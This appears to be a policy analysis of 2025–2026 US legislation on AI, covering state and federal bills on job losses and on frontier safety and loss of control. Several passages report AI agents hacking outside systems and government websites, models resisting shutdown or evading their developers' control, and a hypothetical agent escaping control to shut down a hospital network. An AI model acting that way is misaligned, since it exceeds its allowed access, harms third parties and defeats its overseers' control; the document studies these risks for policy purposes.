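These cases are very little evidence for a prediction, but they suggest that worries about AI and jobs will lead to many bills but few strong laws. The 400 claims handlers in the Ohio example are easy to find, but it is hard to prove that AI caused any particular dismissal, much as a rejected applicant can't prove bias. Employers are also organized in every state, and many of the remedies would divide the political parties.

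Cost is another problem for jobs bills. CAID found that three Colorado proposals to use AI against wildfires failed in the appropriations process, despite strong public support for the goal. Retraining and income support also need public money. Requiring employers to report layoffs costs much less, so bills that do this should pass more easily.

Rules that protect jobs indirectly may have the best chance of passing. In 2026, Colorado passed a law that requires a qualified person to make the final decision when AI recommends denying a patient's insurance claim. The law also keeps some claims reviewers employed, but its supporters could argue for it on behalf of patients, who attract public support more easily than reviewers do.

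The cases suggest that there will be fewer bills on loss of control than on jobs, and that votes on them will split less by party. Voters can't yet name a victim of loss of control, as they can with chatbots, and some frontier AI companies and their investors can spend more on politics than most industries. But a remedy could be narrow, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A bill is also less likely to revive an old partisan fight, because neither party has a settled position.

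California and New York passed their frontier safety laws without a well-known victim. Still, the chatbot cases suggest that legislatures would act much faster if a system acted against its developers' wishes and hurt people whose names and faces appeared on the news.

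## Bills that followed from worries about jobs

By the summer of 2026, worries about jobs had led to many AI bills but very few laws. The *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), in which the law firm Steptoe follows selected bills in five states, listed 27 on employment as of August 3. Twenty-one had failed, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed one, and none had become law. It also listed four new laws on AI developers, though one of them only orders a study. On September 30, Newsom signed a group of union-backed bills on AI at work.

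| Remedy | Bill | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Hawley–Warner bill (Congress) | Quarterly figures on jobs lost and gained because of AI | Sent to a Senate committee in November 2025, not enacted |
| Reporting | SB 951 (California) | Details of the automated work in mass layoff notices | Law |
| Reporting | SB 5 (Connecticut) | A statement in mass layoff notices of whether AI was involved | Law, layoff rule in force since October 2026 |
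| Reporting | S8706 (New York) | Annual company reports on AI and employment | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor as of August |
| Limits on management | SB 947 (California) | Human oversight when software is used to fire or discipline | Law, takes effect July 2027 |
| Limits on replacement | SB 928 and AB 2148 (California) | Human faculty at state universities, human staff in public schools | Law |
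| Training | Right-to-retraining bills (New Jersey, Congress) | Retraining for workers whose jobs technology threatens | Introduced, not enacted |
| Tax | Workforce Stabilization Act (New York) | A 2 percent surcharge on some companies that use AI | Failed |

### An estimate of 97 million lost jobs

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions published one of the largest estimates of potential job losses, warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Sanders led the committee's minority, so the report did not represent the whole committee's position.

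The staff used ChatGPT to estimate, from federal descriptions of each occupation, how much of the work machines could take over within a decade. The estimates included 89 percent for fast-food and counter workers, 64 percent for accountants, 47 percent for truck drivers and 40 percent for registered nurses. Across all occupations, the total was about 97 million jobs, or roughly 6 in 10 U.S. payroll jobs.

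A chatbot's opinion about the future of accounting is not a forecast, and a differently worded prompt might have produced different percentages. A bigger problem is inferring job losses from the share of work that machines can do. Suppose machines can do 64 percent of the work of 100 accountants at a firm. The firm needs 36 accountants if clients want the same amount of accounting as before, but 72 if accounting gets cheaper and clients order twice as much. The estimate also doesn't subtract any new jobs that AI creates.

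None of this proves that 97 million is too high, since AI has improved a lot since the report came out. But the figure estimates what machines might be able to do, and a legislator planning a budget needs to know how many people will be out of work and when.

The report's proposals included a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and seats for workers on company boards. A month later, the same committee received a much more modest bill that would require companies to count the jobs affected by AI. After the report, Sanders also sponsored a bill on data centers with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

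### Counting AI layoffs

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Congress on November 5, would apply to publicly traded companies and federal agencies. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, they would have to tell the Labor Department how many people they had:

- laid off because AI replaced or automated their work
- hired because of AI
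- decided not to replace, because AI now did the job
- started retraining because of AI

The department would publish the results within 60 days after the quarter ends. It would have 180 days after the bill became law to decide which privately held companies must report. The bill has no penalty for a company that reports late, inaccurately or not at all.

In a statement from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025), Hawley cited projections that AI could drive unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years. A quarterly survey is a small response to that forecast, but a populist Republican and a moderate Democrat can both support it.

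Under the bill, the Ohio insurer that laid off 400 claims handlers would have to report the layoffs if its shares are publicly traded and the layoffs were "substantially due" to AI. If it had also lost a large client that spring, it could perhaps report none. The bill doesn't address how AI systems behave, and any extra information the department requests must be about jobs. At most, the figures would show how fast companies are handing work over to AI, which would be somewhat useful to people worried about loss of control.

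States have mostly added questions about AI to the layoff notices that employers already file. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of many plant closings and mass layoffs. In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to its own WARN form for employers to mark if "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the job losses. More than 160 companies filed notices over the next year, and none reported that AI had contributed, according to the National Law Review.

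AI may have caused none of those layoffs, or employers may have seen no benefit in ticking a box that invites bad publicity. Companies can have the opposite incentive when they talk to investors. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a catalog of policies on AI and work from the research institute Brookings, mentions the suspicion that some technology companies blame AI for layoffs to hide earlier over-hiring.

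Connecticut's new law requires a similar disclosure. Since October 1, employers filing a federal layoff notice with the state have had to say whether the layoffs are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change", according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. That wording is broader than "substantially due", so employers should find it harder to answer no.

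California's SB 951, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, began as a much stronger bill. The successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show how much legislators took out:

| | An early version | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of AI layoffs | 90 days, if they affect 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce | 60 days, under existing rules for mass layoffs |
| Notice to the state when AI leads a company to stop hiring | Yes | No |
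| First claim on other jobs with the same employer | Yes, at employers with more than 100 workers | No |
| Back pay for workers who get no notice | Up to 60 days | No addition to existing law |

The law requires employers that replace workers with automation to name the job functions that software will take over. The state will publish quarterly summaries and must report to the legislature by January 2028 on AI's effect on hiring. Dropping the hiring notices may have deprived the state of its best data, because a company can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off.

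The Automation Displacement Protection Act, a New York bill that failed, had the same 90-day requirement and thresholds as the early California version. It would also have given workers a 90-day transition period on the job.

New York's legislature passed a reporting bill sponsored by Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblyman Harry Bronson. The votes were 38–22 in the Senate and 105–35 in the Assembly (Whittaker, 2026). According to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*, the bill covers businesses in the state with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded ones. Each year, they would estimate how many employees AI had displaced, how many it had led them to hire, and whose hours had changed.

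Of the reporting bills, this one could help most with risks other than job loss. Companies would also have to describe their measures for "oversight, risk reduction, or other protections" in using AI, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The bill would also cover AI developers that have more than 50 employees and do business in New York. But the reports would go to the Labor Department, which has no particular expertise in frontier models, and a company could probably comply with a few vague sentences.

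Governor Kathy Hochul had not taken a public position on the bill when the National Law Review covered it. One critic quoted in the article thought annual reports from employers would go out of date too quickly, and suggested that the state get information from AI labs instead. This alternative might do more for security than the bill, because state officials would be in regular contact with the companies that build the models.

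### Limits on firing and replacing people

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on the use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and firing. HR Dive reported that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", which applied even to businesses using harmless tools. In 2026 McNerney proposed SB 947, whose main rules concern discipline and firing. The state Senate passed it 29–9, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). Newsom signed it.

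From July 2027, a California law will bar employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it heavily, a person has to check the decision. The employee must get a written notice and can ask for a description of the data the software used. The law also bans some other uses of such software. Steptoe's list of these in August, before the final amendments, included inferring a worker's legally protected status and predicting workers' behavior. Each violation can cost the employer $500. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed two provisions from earlier versions, which would have let workers sue on their own and get a copy of their last 12 months of data.

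SB 947 would not have helped the 400 claims handlers, because its rules on firing apply when software chooses which workers to dismiss. Their employer used software to do their work, but its managers made the decision to let them go.

Laws against replacing workers with AI are much narrower. SB 928 prohibits California State University from replacing faculty with AI, AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people, and AB 1979 keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) also lists a law that gives customers a human service representative within 15 minutes of asking, which protects some call center jobs without mentioning them. Illinois had already passed laws in 2025 against using AI in place of community college faculty and mental health professionals. Legislative trackers probably classify these as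 education or health laws, which makes them easy to miss in a search for laws on jobs.

The protected occupations, professors, teachers and nurses, have strong unions in California, while insurance claims handlers seldom have one. Brookings researchers analyzed more than 1,000 American occupations in 2024 and found that workers in jobs more exposed to AI are less likely to belong to a union, a pattern they called "the great mismatch". If such laws pass because of unions, they won't protect most of the workers AI is most likely to replace.

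Other employment laws mostly address a different problem, bias. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm, described states as moving from simple disclosure to audits, reporting and duties to prevent discrimination. That description overstates the change, since one of the firm's main examples is Colorado's replacement law, which is weaker than the original. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, conceded that California's new protections for workers were also some of the only ones in the country.

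SB 947 comes closer than the replacement laws to the idea behind rules on loss of control, because it stops a machine from making a serious decision alone. But an employer could comply while using a model that nobody had tested for dangerous behavior. The law also exempts the development of military, space and aviation products where federal law or a federal contract reasonably requires automated decisions. Those are some of the workplaces where a security failure could do the most damage.

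### Training

Retraining is the easiest remedy to support because it gives workers something and leaves employers free to automate. Brookings calls it the centerpiece of the Trump administration's policy on AI and jobs. A right to retraining would go further, and New Jersey legislators have introduced more bills on it than legislators in most other states.

Brookings also mentions a stalled federal version from before the pandemic. This is probably the Workers' Right to Training Act, which Sherrod Brown introduced in 2019. It would have required employers to train workers whose jobs new technology was about to change or eliminate.

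The United States spends little on job training compared with other rich countries, and Brookings says it gets a poor return on that money. Former labor secretary Tom Perez popularized the term "train-and-pray" for such programs. Training doesn't create the jobs it prepares people for, and retraining bills don't address frontier AI.

### Taxes and income support

New York legislators proposed at least two taxes on automation in the latest session. The Robot Tax Act would have put a surcharge on corporations that replace workers with technology. The Workforce Stabilization Act would have imposed a surcharge of 2 percent of business income on corporations that use AI or data mining, or that displace more than a set number of employees with AI. According to Steptoe, a company could owe this second surcharge without laying anyone off. Both bills failed, as did one that would have denied the state's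 film tax credit to productions that replaced people with AI.

Bill Gates suggested a robot tax almost a decade ago to slow automation and pay for retraining. Newer ideas in the Brookings catalog include better unemployment insurance for white-collar workers, wage insurance for people whose next job pays less, and a public fund that would give everybody a share in AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published papers on such ideas. Compensation was the least common response in the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied.

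The Workforce Stabilization Act had one provision that resembles safety regulation. Businesses would have had to assess an AI tool's impact and file the assessment with the Labor Department before using the tool. But an accounting firm installing a new AI agent is badly placed to find out whether the agent would resist being shut down, so the developer would have to test for that.

Steptoe's employment list also includes a New York bill that seems to belong under safety. The bill, which failed too, would have required certain organizations that use AI to file "responsible capability scaling policies" with the state. The term usually refers to plans for adding safeguards as AI systems become more powerful.

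Even a successful tax would do little about loss of control, because it would fall on the companies that use AI, not the ones that develop it. Brookings presents slowing automation as a way to buy time without undermining AI development. That is sensible if the danger is unemployment, but a policy that leaves development alone does little to address the risk that the next model will be dangerous.

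### Why so much worry leads to so few laws

A government that wants to tax AI layoffs, or pay the people who lose their jobs in them, first has to identify which layoffs AI caused. Brookings reports that every existing tracker relies on indirect signs, such as layoffs in occupations that AI could affect. Tariffs, oil prices and over-hiring during the pandemic also affect how many people companies employ. If laid-off workers had to prove that AI was responsible in order to collect a special benefit, employers and workers would argue over the causes of dismissals.

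This may be why reporting bills have come first. They are meant to supply the missing evidence, but they rely on employers to say whether AI caused their own job cuts, and New York's checkbox suggests that this approach can fail.

Cost also counts against retraining and income support. Notices cost the state little but put the work on employers, who resist them. Liz Shuler, president of the national union federation AFL-CIO, said that companies had spent millions of dollars trying to defeat California's bills. She has good reason to emphasize the opposition, but the amendments to SB 947 and SB 951 look like the result of hard bargaining. The CHRO Association, a group for human resources executives, notes in *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report* that Hochul has vetoed other substantial AI bills after pressure from business.

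Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that California union leaders told Governor Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He had vetoed several union-backed AI bills the year before. In 2026 he signed seven of the nine, and the two he rejected would have protected health care workers.

Public worry about jobs rose over that year, so it may also have changed Newsom's mind. But it rose across the country, and no other state passed a comparable package. Organized members may influence legislators more than widespread concern does, as with the Sierra Club and climate laws. Legislatures may do little about public worry over jobs unless a union presses them to act.

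### Support that came before policy

Politicians also lack a program they agree on. Leicht argued in *AI & Jobs* that political support for action on AI and jobs was growing before anyone had a policy worth supporting. He judged ideas by whether a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce them as a bill immediately, and he thought none of the existing ideas met that standard.

A year or so later, Brookings found the opposite of a shortage, describing the flurry of proposals as "a soup, not a plan". It sorts them into four groups, which make it possible to check Leicht's objections against what legislators have done since:

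| Brookings' group | Examples | Leicht's objection to such ideas | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes, which slow automation | Human review, bans on replacing staff | They look like red tape, and economies that use them fall behind | Laws in several states, most of all California |
| Steers, which influence employers' choices | Taxes on replacing workers | AI companies are building autonomous agents and are hard to turn around | New York's tax bills failed |
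| Buffers, which reduce the harm | Retraining, unemployment insurance | Little said on these | Wide support for training, little else |
| Shifts, which change the role of work | Basic income, public wealth funds, shorter weeks | Basic income is unpopular, and a government could stop paying it | Mostly proposals from companies and Sanders |

Leicht wrongly expected both parties to avoid the brakes, partly because he thought they cared more about pleasing other groups than unions. Newsom evidently did want to please unions. Politicians in conservative states have accepted some brakes too, since Brookings finds that states across the political spectrum now require human judgment in sensitive decisions such as health insurance claims.

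He was more accurate in predicting that politicians without good new ideas would adapt old ones. Several states have amended or tried to amend the WARN Act, which dates from 1988. None of the laws passed so far would do much for a country losing millions of jobs. Proposals on that scale, such as a basic income or a public wealth fund, still look like poor choices for a mainstream politician's next bill.

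Leicht also warned that AI developers and safety organizations would lose their place in the debate if they had nothing useful to offer on jobs. Unions sponsored the California bills, which dealt with labor's concerns, and unsurprisingly none of the main ones requires model testing or safety incident reports. Connecticut addressed both jobs and AI safety in one law. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the 74-page law that Governor Ned Lamont signed in May covers frontier models, children's use of AI companions, hiring software and labels on synthetic content, and its layoff rule is a small part. The frontier provisions may do little more than protect whistleblowers, but a legislator who wanted the layoff rule had to vote for them too.

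## Bills on loss of control and security, and what put them on the agenda

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI, but Congress has not. In September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems and employees of AI companies warned the public about their own products, members of both parties pushed for a federal law. Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month. Democrats then won both chambers, and by December they were debating which committee should handle AI from January 2027.

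### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, written by State Senator Scott Wiener and signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for reducing catastrophic risks. According to Brookings, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Some of these are security risks, such as a model helping to design a new biological weapon or running an attack on the power grid. Another, a model carrying out harmful actions at scale without meaningful human oversight, comes close to loss of control. The plan also has to explain how the company protects its unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

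New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, similarly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, which can show whether a company follows the plan it published.

The think tank CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the most demanding ones failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Two of Wiener's bills fit this pattern. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the tougher one in 2024 and signed the other, SB 53, a year later.

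Elections seem to have played little part in the California and New York laws. Neither state elected its legislature in 2025, and both bills passed before data centers and AI became major campaign subjects. Bores and Wiener announced runs for Congress that October, after the bills had passed. They may have wanted a well-known law to campaign on, but then the bill led to the campaign message, the reverse of the Ohio example. Illinois is harder to judge because it passed SB 315 in an election year.

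### How the main federal bill lost its workforce provisions

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of national AI rules called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered workforce development and AI literacy as well as cybersecurity and frontier models.

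Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were divided between compromise and sweeping regulation, and that a leading House Democrat undercut the plan.

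On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill has nine sections, and the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no workforce development provisions in any of them. The leading House bill on loss of control got further without jobs provisions than with them. The sponsors may have dropped the subject to make agreement easier, or to keep more committees from claiming jurisdiction over the bill.

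Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute had criticized the draft, but called the new version the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Purser particularly liked the narrower preemption and the auditing rules. Support for auditing is unsurprising from an institute that works on verifying AI systems, but the new version did narrow the preemption of state law.

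### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill puts more duties on bigger companies, and each tier also has to meet the requirements of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, tell the government about critical safety incidents |
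| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass an annual outside audit of compliance, register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess continuously whether the safeguards are good enough |

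The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model helping someone build a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. It does not count job losses, however many there are.

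Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and shuts down a hospital network for two days, killing nobody but causing $40 million in damage. The developer would have to report this, because loss of control is a critical safety incident whether or not it causes a catastrophe. The commerce secretary could suspend the model only after finding that it posed an imminent risk of far greater harm.

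That power to suspend is the strongest part of the bill. The secretary could stop a company from developing, releasing or even internally using a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and could be renewed only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

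The bill's weaker part is its standard for ordinary oversight, under which outside assessors would judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A developer that promised enormous economic growth could therefore argue for accepting more danger, and the promise would be hard to check in advance. The bill also makes these emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, so an agency could not use a better method if it had one.

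Obernolte presented the bill as a way to protect Americans and keep the country ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He also wanted to give developers "clear rules of the road". His case for this safety bill used the same growth and competition themes as the Republican campaign.

### The rival federal proposals

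| Proposal | Danger it addresses | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | "Adverse AI incidents", from loss of control to damage to labor markets | Energy Department program to test advanced AI |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Systems that people can't stop | Require a "kill switch" that a person can activate |
| Kennedy bill | Systems that people can't stop | Require a kill switch controlled by companies, not the government |
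| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Catastrophic risks | Duty of care for developers, government power to block a release |
| Hawley liability plan | Hacking by AI agents | Liability for reckless design or reckless use |
| Sanders bill | Superintelligence | Permanent ban, new cabinet department for AI |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938 a year before the incidents of 2026. It is the only proposal in the table that treats jobs and loss of control as parts of one problem. The bill's list of adverse incidents includes loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The Energy Department could test whether a model resists shutdown, but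 it would have a much harder time testing how many accountants employers will dismiss because of the model, since that depends on the employers.

A kill switch is easy to explain to voters, which probably helps these bills. But it can't stop a stolen copy of a model running outside the company's servers, and it doesn't help until somebody notices a problem.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. Hawley compared AI agents to other products, whose makers pay if they build them recklessly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that existing civil law could cover many such cases. He said criminal hacking laws might not, because they were written for human offenders and require prosecutors to prove intent. He favored strict liability, under which developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

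The draft from Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a company could have challenged a blocked release in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. Those are security risks, and a law written only for them might not cover an AI agent that causes harm without being told to.

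### What would happen to the state laws

The federal proposals negotiated between the parties would all replace some state laws with national rules. According to Roll Call (2026), the June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. The overridden laws would have included a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

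The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, and it is aimed at the same three state laws. States would keep their laws on children and their rules for government purchases and for companies that use AI. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive safety reports and enforce parts of the federal law. The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

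California's new limits on using software to fire workers would probably stay in force under the FRONTIER Act, since they regulate employers who use AI. So the bill would take frontier safety regulation away from the states but leave them most policy on AI and jobs. This is risky for people worried about loss of control, because if the federal law were weak or badly enforced, the states would have little power to make up for it.

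### September 2026

AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their frontier models hacked other systems, including government websites. In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence.

Congress responded quickly, at least in public statements. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted the kill switch bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Obernolte and Trahan pressed for the FRONTIER Act. Two other House members, one from each party, set up a caucus for small AI businesses and wanted it to work on federal rules as well. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks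 rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings revived proposals members had already written.

Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" had removed any doubt about what such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

Republican leaders disagreed. On September 13 House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and he signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election. The next day President Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and called AI and data centers the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". Trump used an economic argument against a safety argument, though his was about growth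 rather than layoffs.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to pass his kill switch bill on September 16. This procedure skips the usual debate, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. Kennedy considered it the only realistic option. According to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them too.

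The proposals became more ambitious as they became less likely to pass. On September 23 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar said that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a text. Much of the dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that government experts take part.

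On the same day, Trump and Johnson met AI executives in private. The executives signed a commitment to controls and audits, which Trump called "morally binding" but which had no legal force.

Hawley held a hearing on rogue agents on September 30. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the safety group Apollo Research, asked for mandatory evaluations while companies are still developing models and using them internally. He also wanted companies to preserve agents' written reasoning so that investigators could trace what the agents did. Most of the other Republicans on the panel talked about beating China, although Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud, children and incident reporting. Democrats wanted mandatory standards. The hearing made loss of control a public subject in the Senate, but it didn't change the negotiating positions.

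### Did the incidents or the campaign draw attention to loss of control?

If focusing events lead legislators to take up loss of control, they are likely to do so soon after an incident and to mention it. If legislators are instead following campaigns, they are likely to spend their time on the issues candidates are advertising, which in September were mostly data centers and household bills.

The incidents explain September's attention better than the election campaign does. Several members pressed for votes within about a week of the employees' warnings, and Hawley and Blumenthal based their appeal on the hacks. Neither senator was up for re-election in 2026, so they had less reason than most to respond to campaign advertising. A campaign about electricity bills would also be unlikely to produce a sudden demand for tests of rogue agents.

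The campaign explains more about which bills had a chance of passing. A risk that frightened experts got hearings and letters, but the bill most likely to pass addressed electricity costs, which featured in campaign advertisements. In late September, a "relatively toothless" measure on those costs was the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). After the election, Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, planned a single "mega" bill on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy, as Broadband Breakfast reported in December.

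The test doesn't isolate the effect of the hacks. The employees' warnings came at about the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. The warnings were arguments from people legislators had reason to believe, not an event of the kind Birkland studied. September was also the height of the campaign, and polls showed large majorities for AI safety rules, so a member could have been responding to both the hacks and the polls.

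Bullock puts the turning point earlier. In his account, the debate shifted after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability at cyberattacks, and officials in the Trump administration began to take national security risks from AI more seriously. An executive order on AI security, the Illinois bill and the Great American AI Act all came within about two months. The announcement was about what a model could do, so a demonstration of danger may be enough to put security on the agenda without a disaster.

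Some of the bills predate the September events. California and New York passed laws in 2025, S. 2938 dates from the same year, and in July 2026 the FRONTIER Act already named models that evade control. Specialists had worked out these policies while few voters were paying attention. The September events then drew attention to the bills' sponsors, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

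Solender points out that Congress tends to cooperate in crises. After the COVID pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, the Congress of 2021–2022 passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety. But the president at the time wanted those laws. In 2026 the president called the danger a hoax, and the House was about to leave for six weeks because of the election. Campaigning may have hurt the safety bills more by leaving less time to pass them than by shifting attention to jobs.

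### Why the choice of committee matters

Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. Lawfare found that about 37 percent of all AI bills in the Senate went to Cruz's Commerce Committee in the 2025–2026 Congress, while the next two busiest committees received 16 percent and 9 percent. Cruz mainly wants deregulation, although Todd Young, an Indiana Republican on the committee, thinks Cruz no longer opposes all AI legislation, according to Gizmodo. Cruz canceled a committee vote planned before the August recess, which delayed the frontier talks. He said he wanted to focus on child safety, so the competing issue in this case was not jobs.

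Hawley had to work around this by holding the hearing on rogue AI agents in the minor subcommittee he chairs, which covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He could call witnesses there, but a hearing is a poor substitute for a vote in the committee that handles most AI bills.

Bills on AI and jobs usually go to different committees than bills on loss of control and security. Hawley and Warner's bill on counting AI layoffs went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee, while the FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. Because these committees hold their own hearings, the two subjects compete much less for hearings than for floor votes and leaders' attention.

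If separate committees handle AI's effects on jobs and AI safety, members who hear about AI only from laid-off workers may never question anyone about a model that escaped its developer's control. With a single committee for all of AI, the same members would hear about both subjects. That could help safety bills, but they would then compete with jobs bills for hearing dates.

### Plans for the new Congress

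Several Democrats want a select committee on AI, which a chamber would set up alongside its permanent committees. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan one to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Lieu privately pitched one for the House, in case Democrats won the chamber.

The office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, gave the most detailed list of what a Senate select committee should cover. He wants the committee to hold hearings on national security concerns, respond to AI's effects on workers and the economy, assess risks to children, privacy, civil rights, elections and critical infrastructure, and examine how much energy AI uses. If the committee held 20 hearings in a year and split them evenly among national security, workers, risks to the public, energy, and how to regulate without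 falling behind, each subject would get four. The list does not name loss of control, so the committee would have to take it up under national security or safeguards.

The idea became part of a leadership fight after the election. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer of New York for majority leader and made AI central to his campaign. At a news conference on November 19, he said "The Senate moves like a glacier" and called for binding safeguards and changes to the Senate procedures that let powerful companies bury bills (Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*).

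That day John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men, asking for a plan on day one and suggesting a select committee with enough power and resources to keep up with the technology (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). His letter starts with young people who can't find a first job because AI has removed "the first rung of the traditional career ladder", then moves on to energy bills, farmers' water and catastrophic risk.

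Hickenlooper's proposals are mostly about safety. He wanted outside evaluation of AI models, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and rules to hold companies accountable. He also asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. He used worries about work to explain why the Senate should act, but none of his proposals would give a graduate a job. This is only one letter in a leadership contest, but it shows a politician moving from jobs to loss of control within a page.

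In reply, Van Hollen proposed a joint committee instead, with members from both parties and both chambers, and said existing committees should keep overseeing the industry (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). His agenda included mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers, the cost of living near data centers, and export controls. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also wants a joint committee, hers on AI safety and modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Congress formed in 1946.

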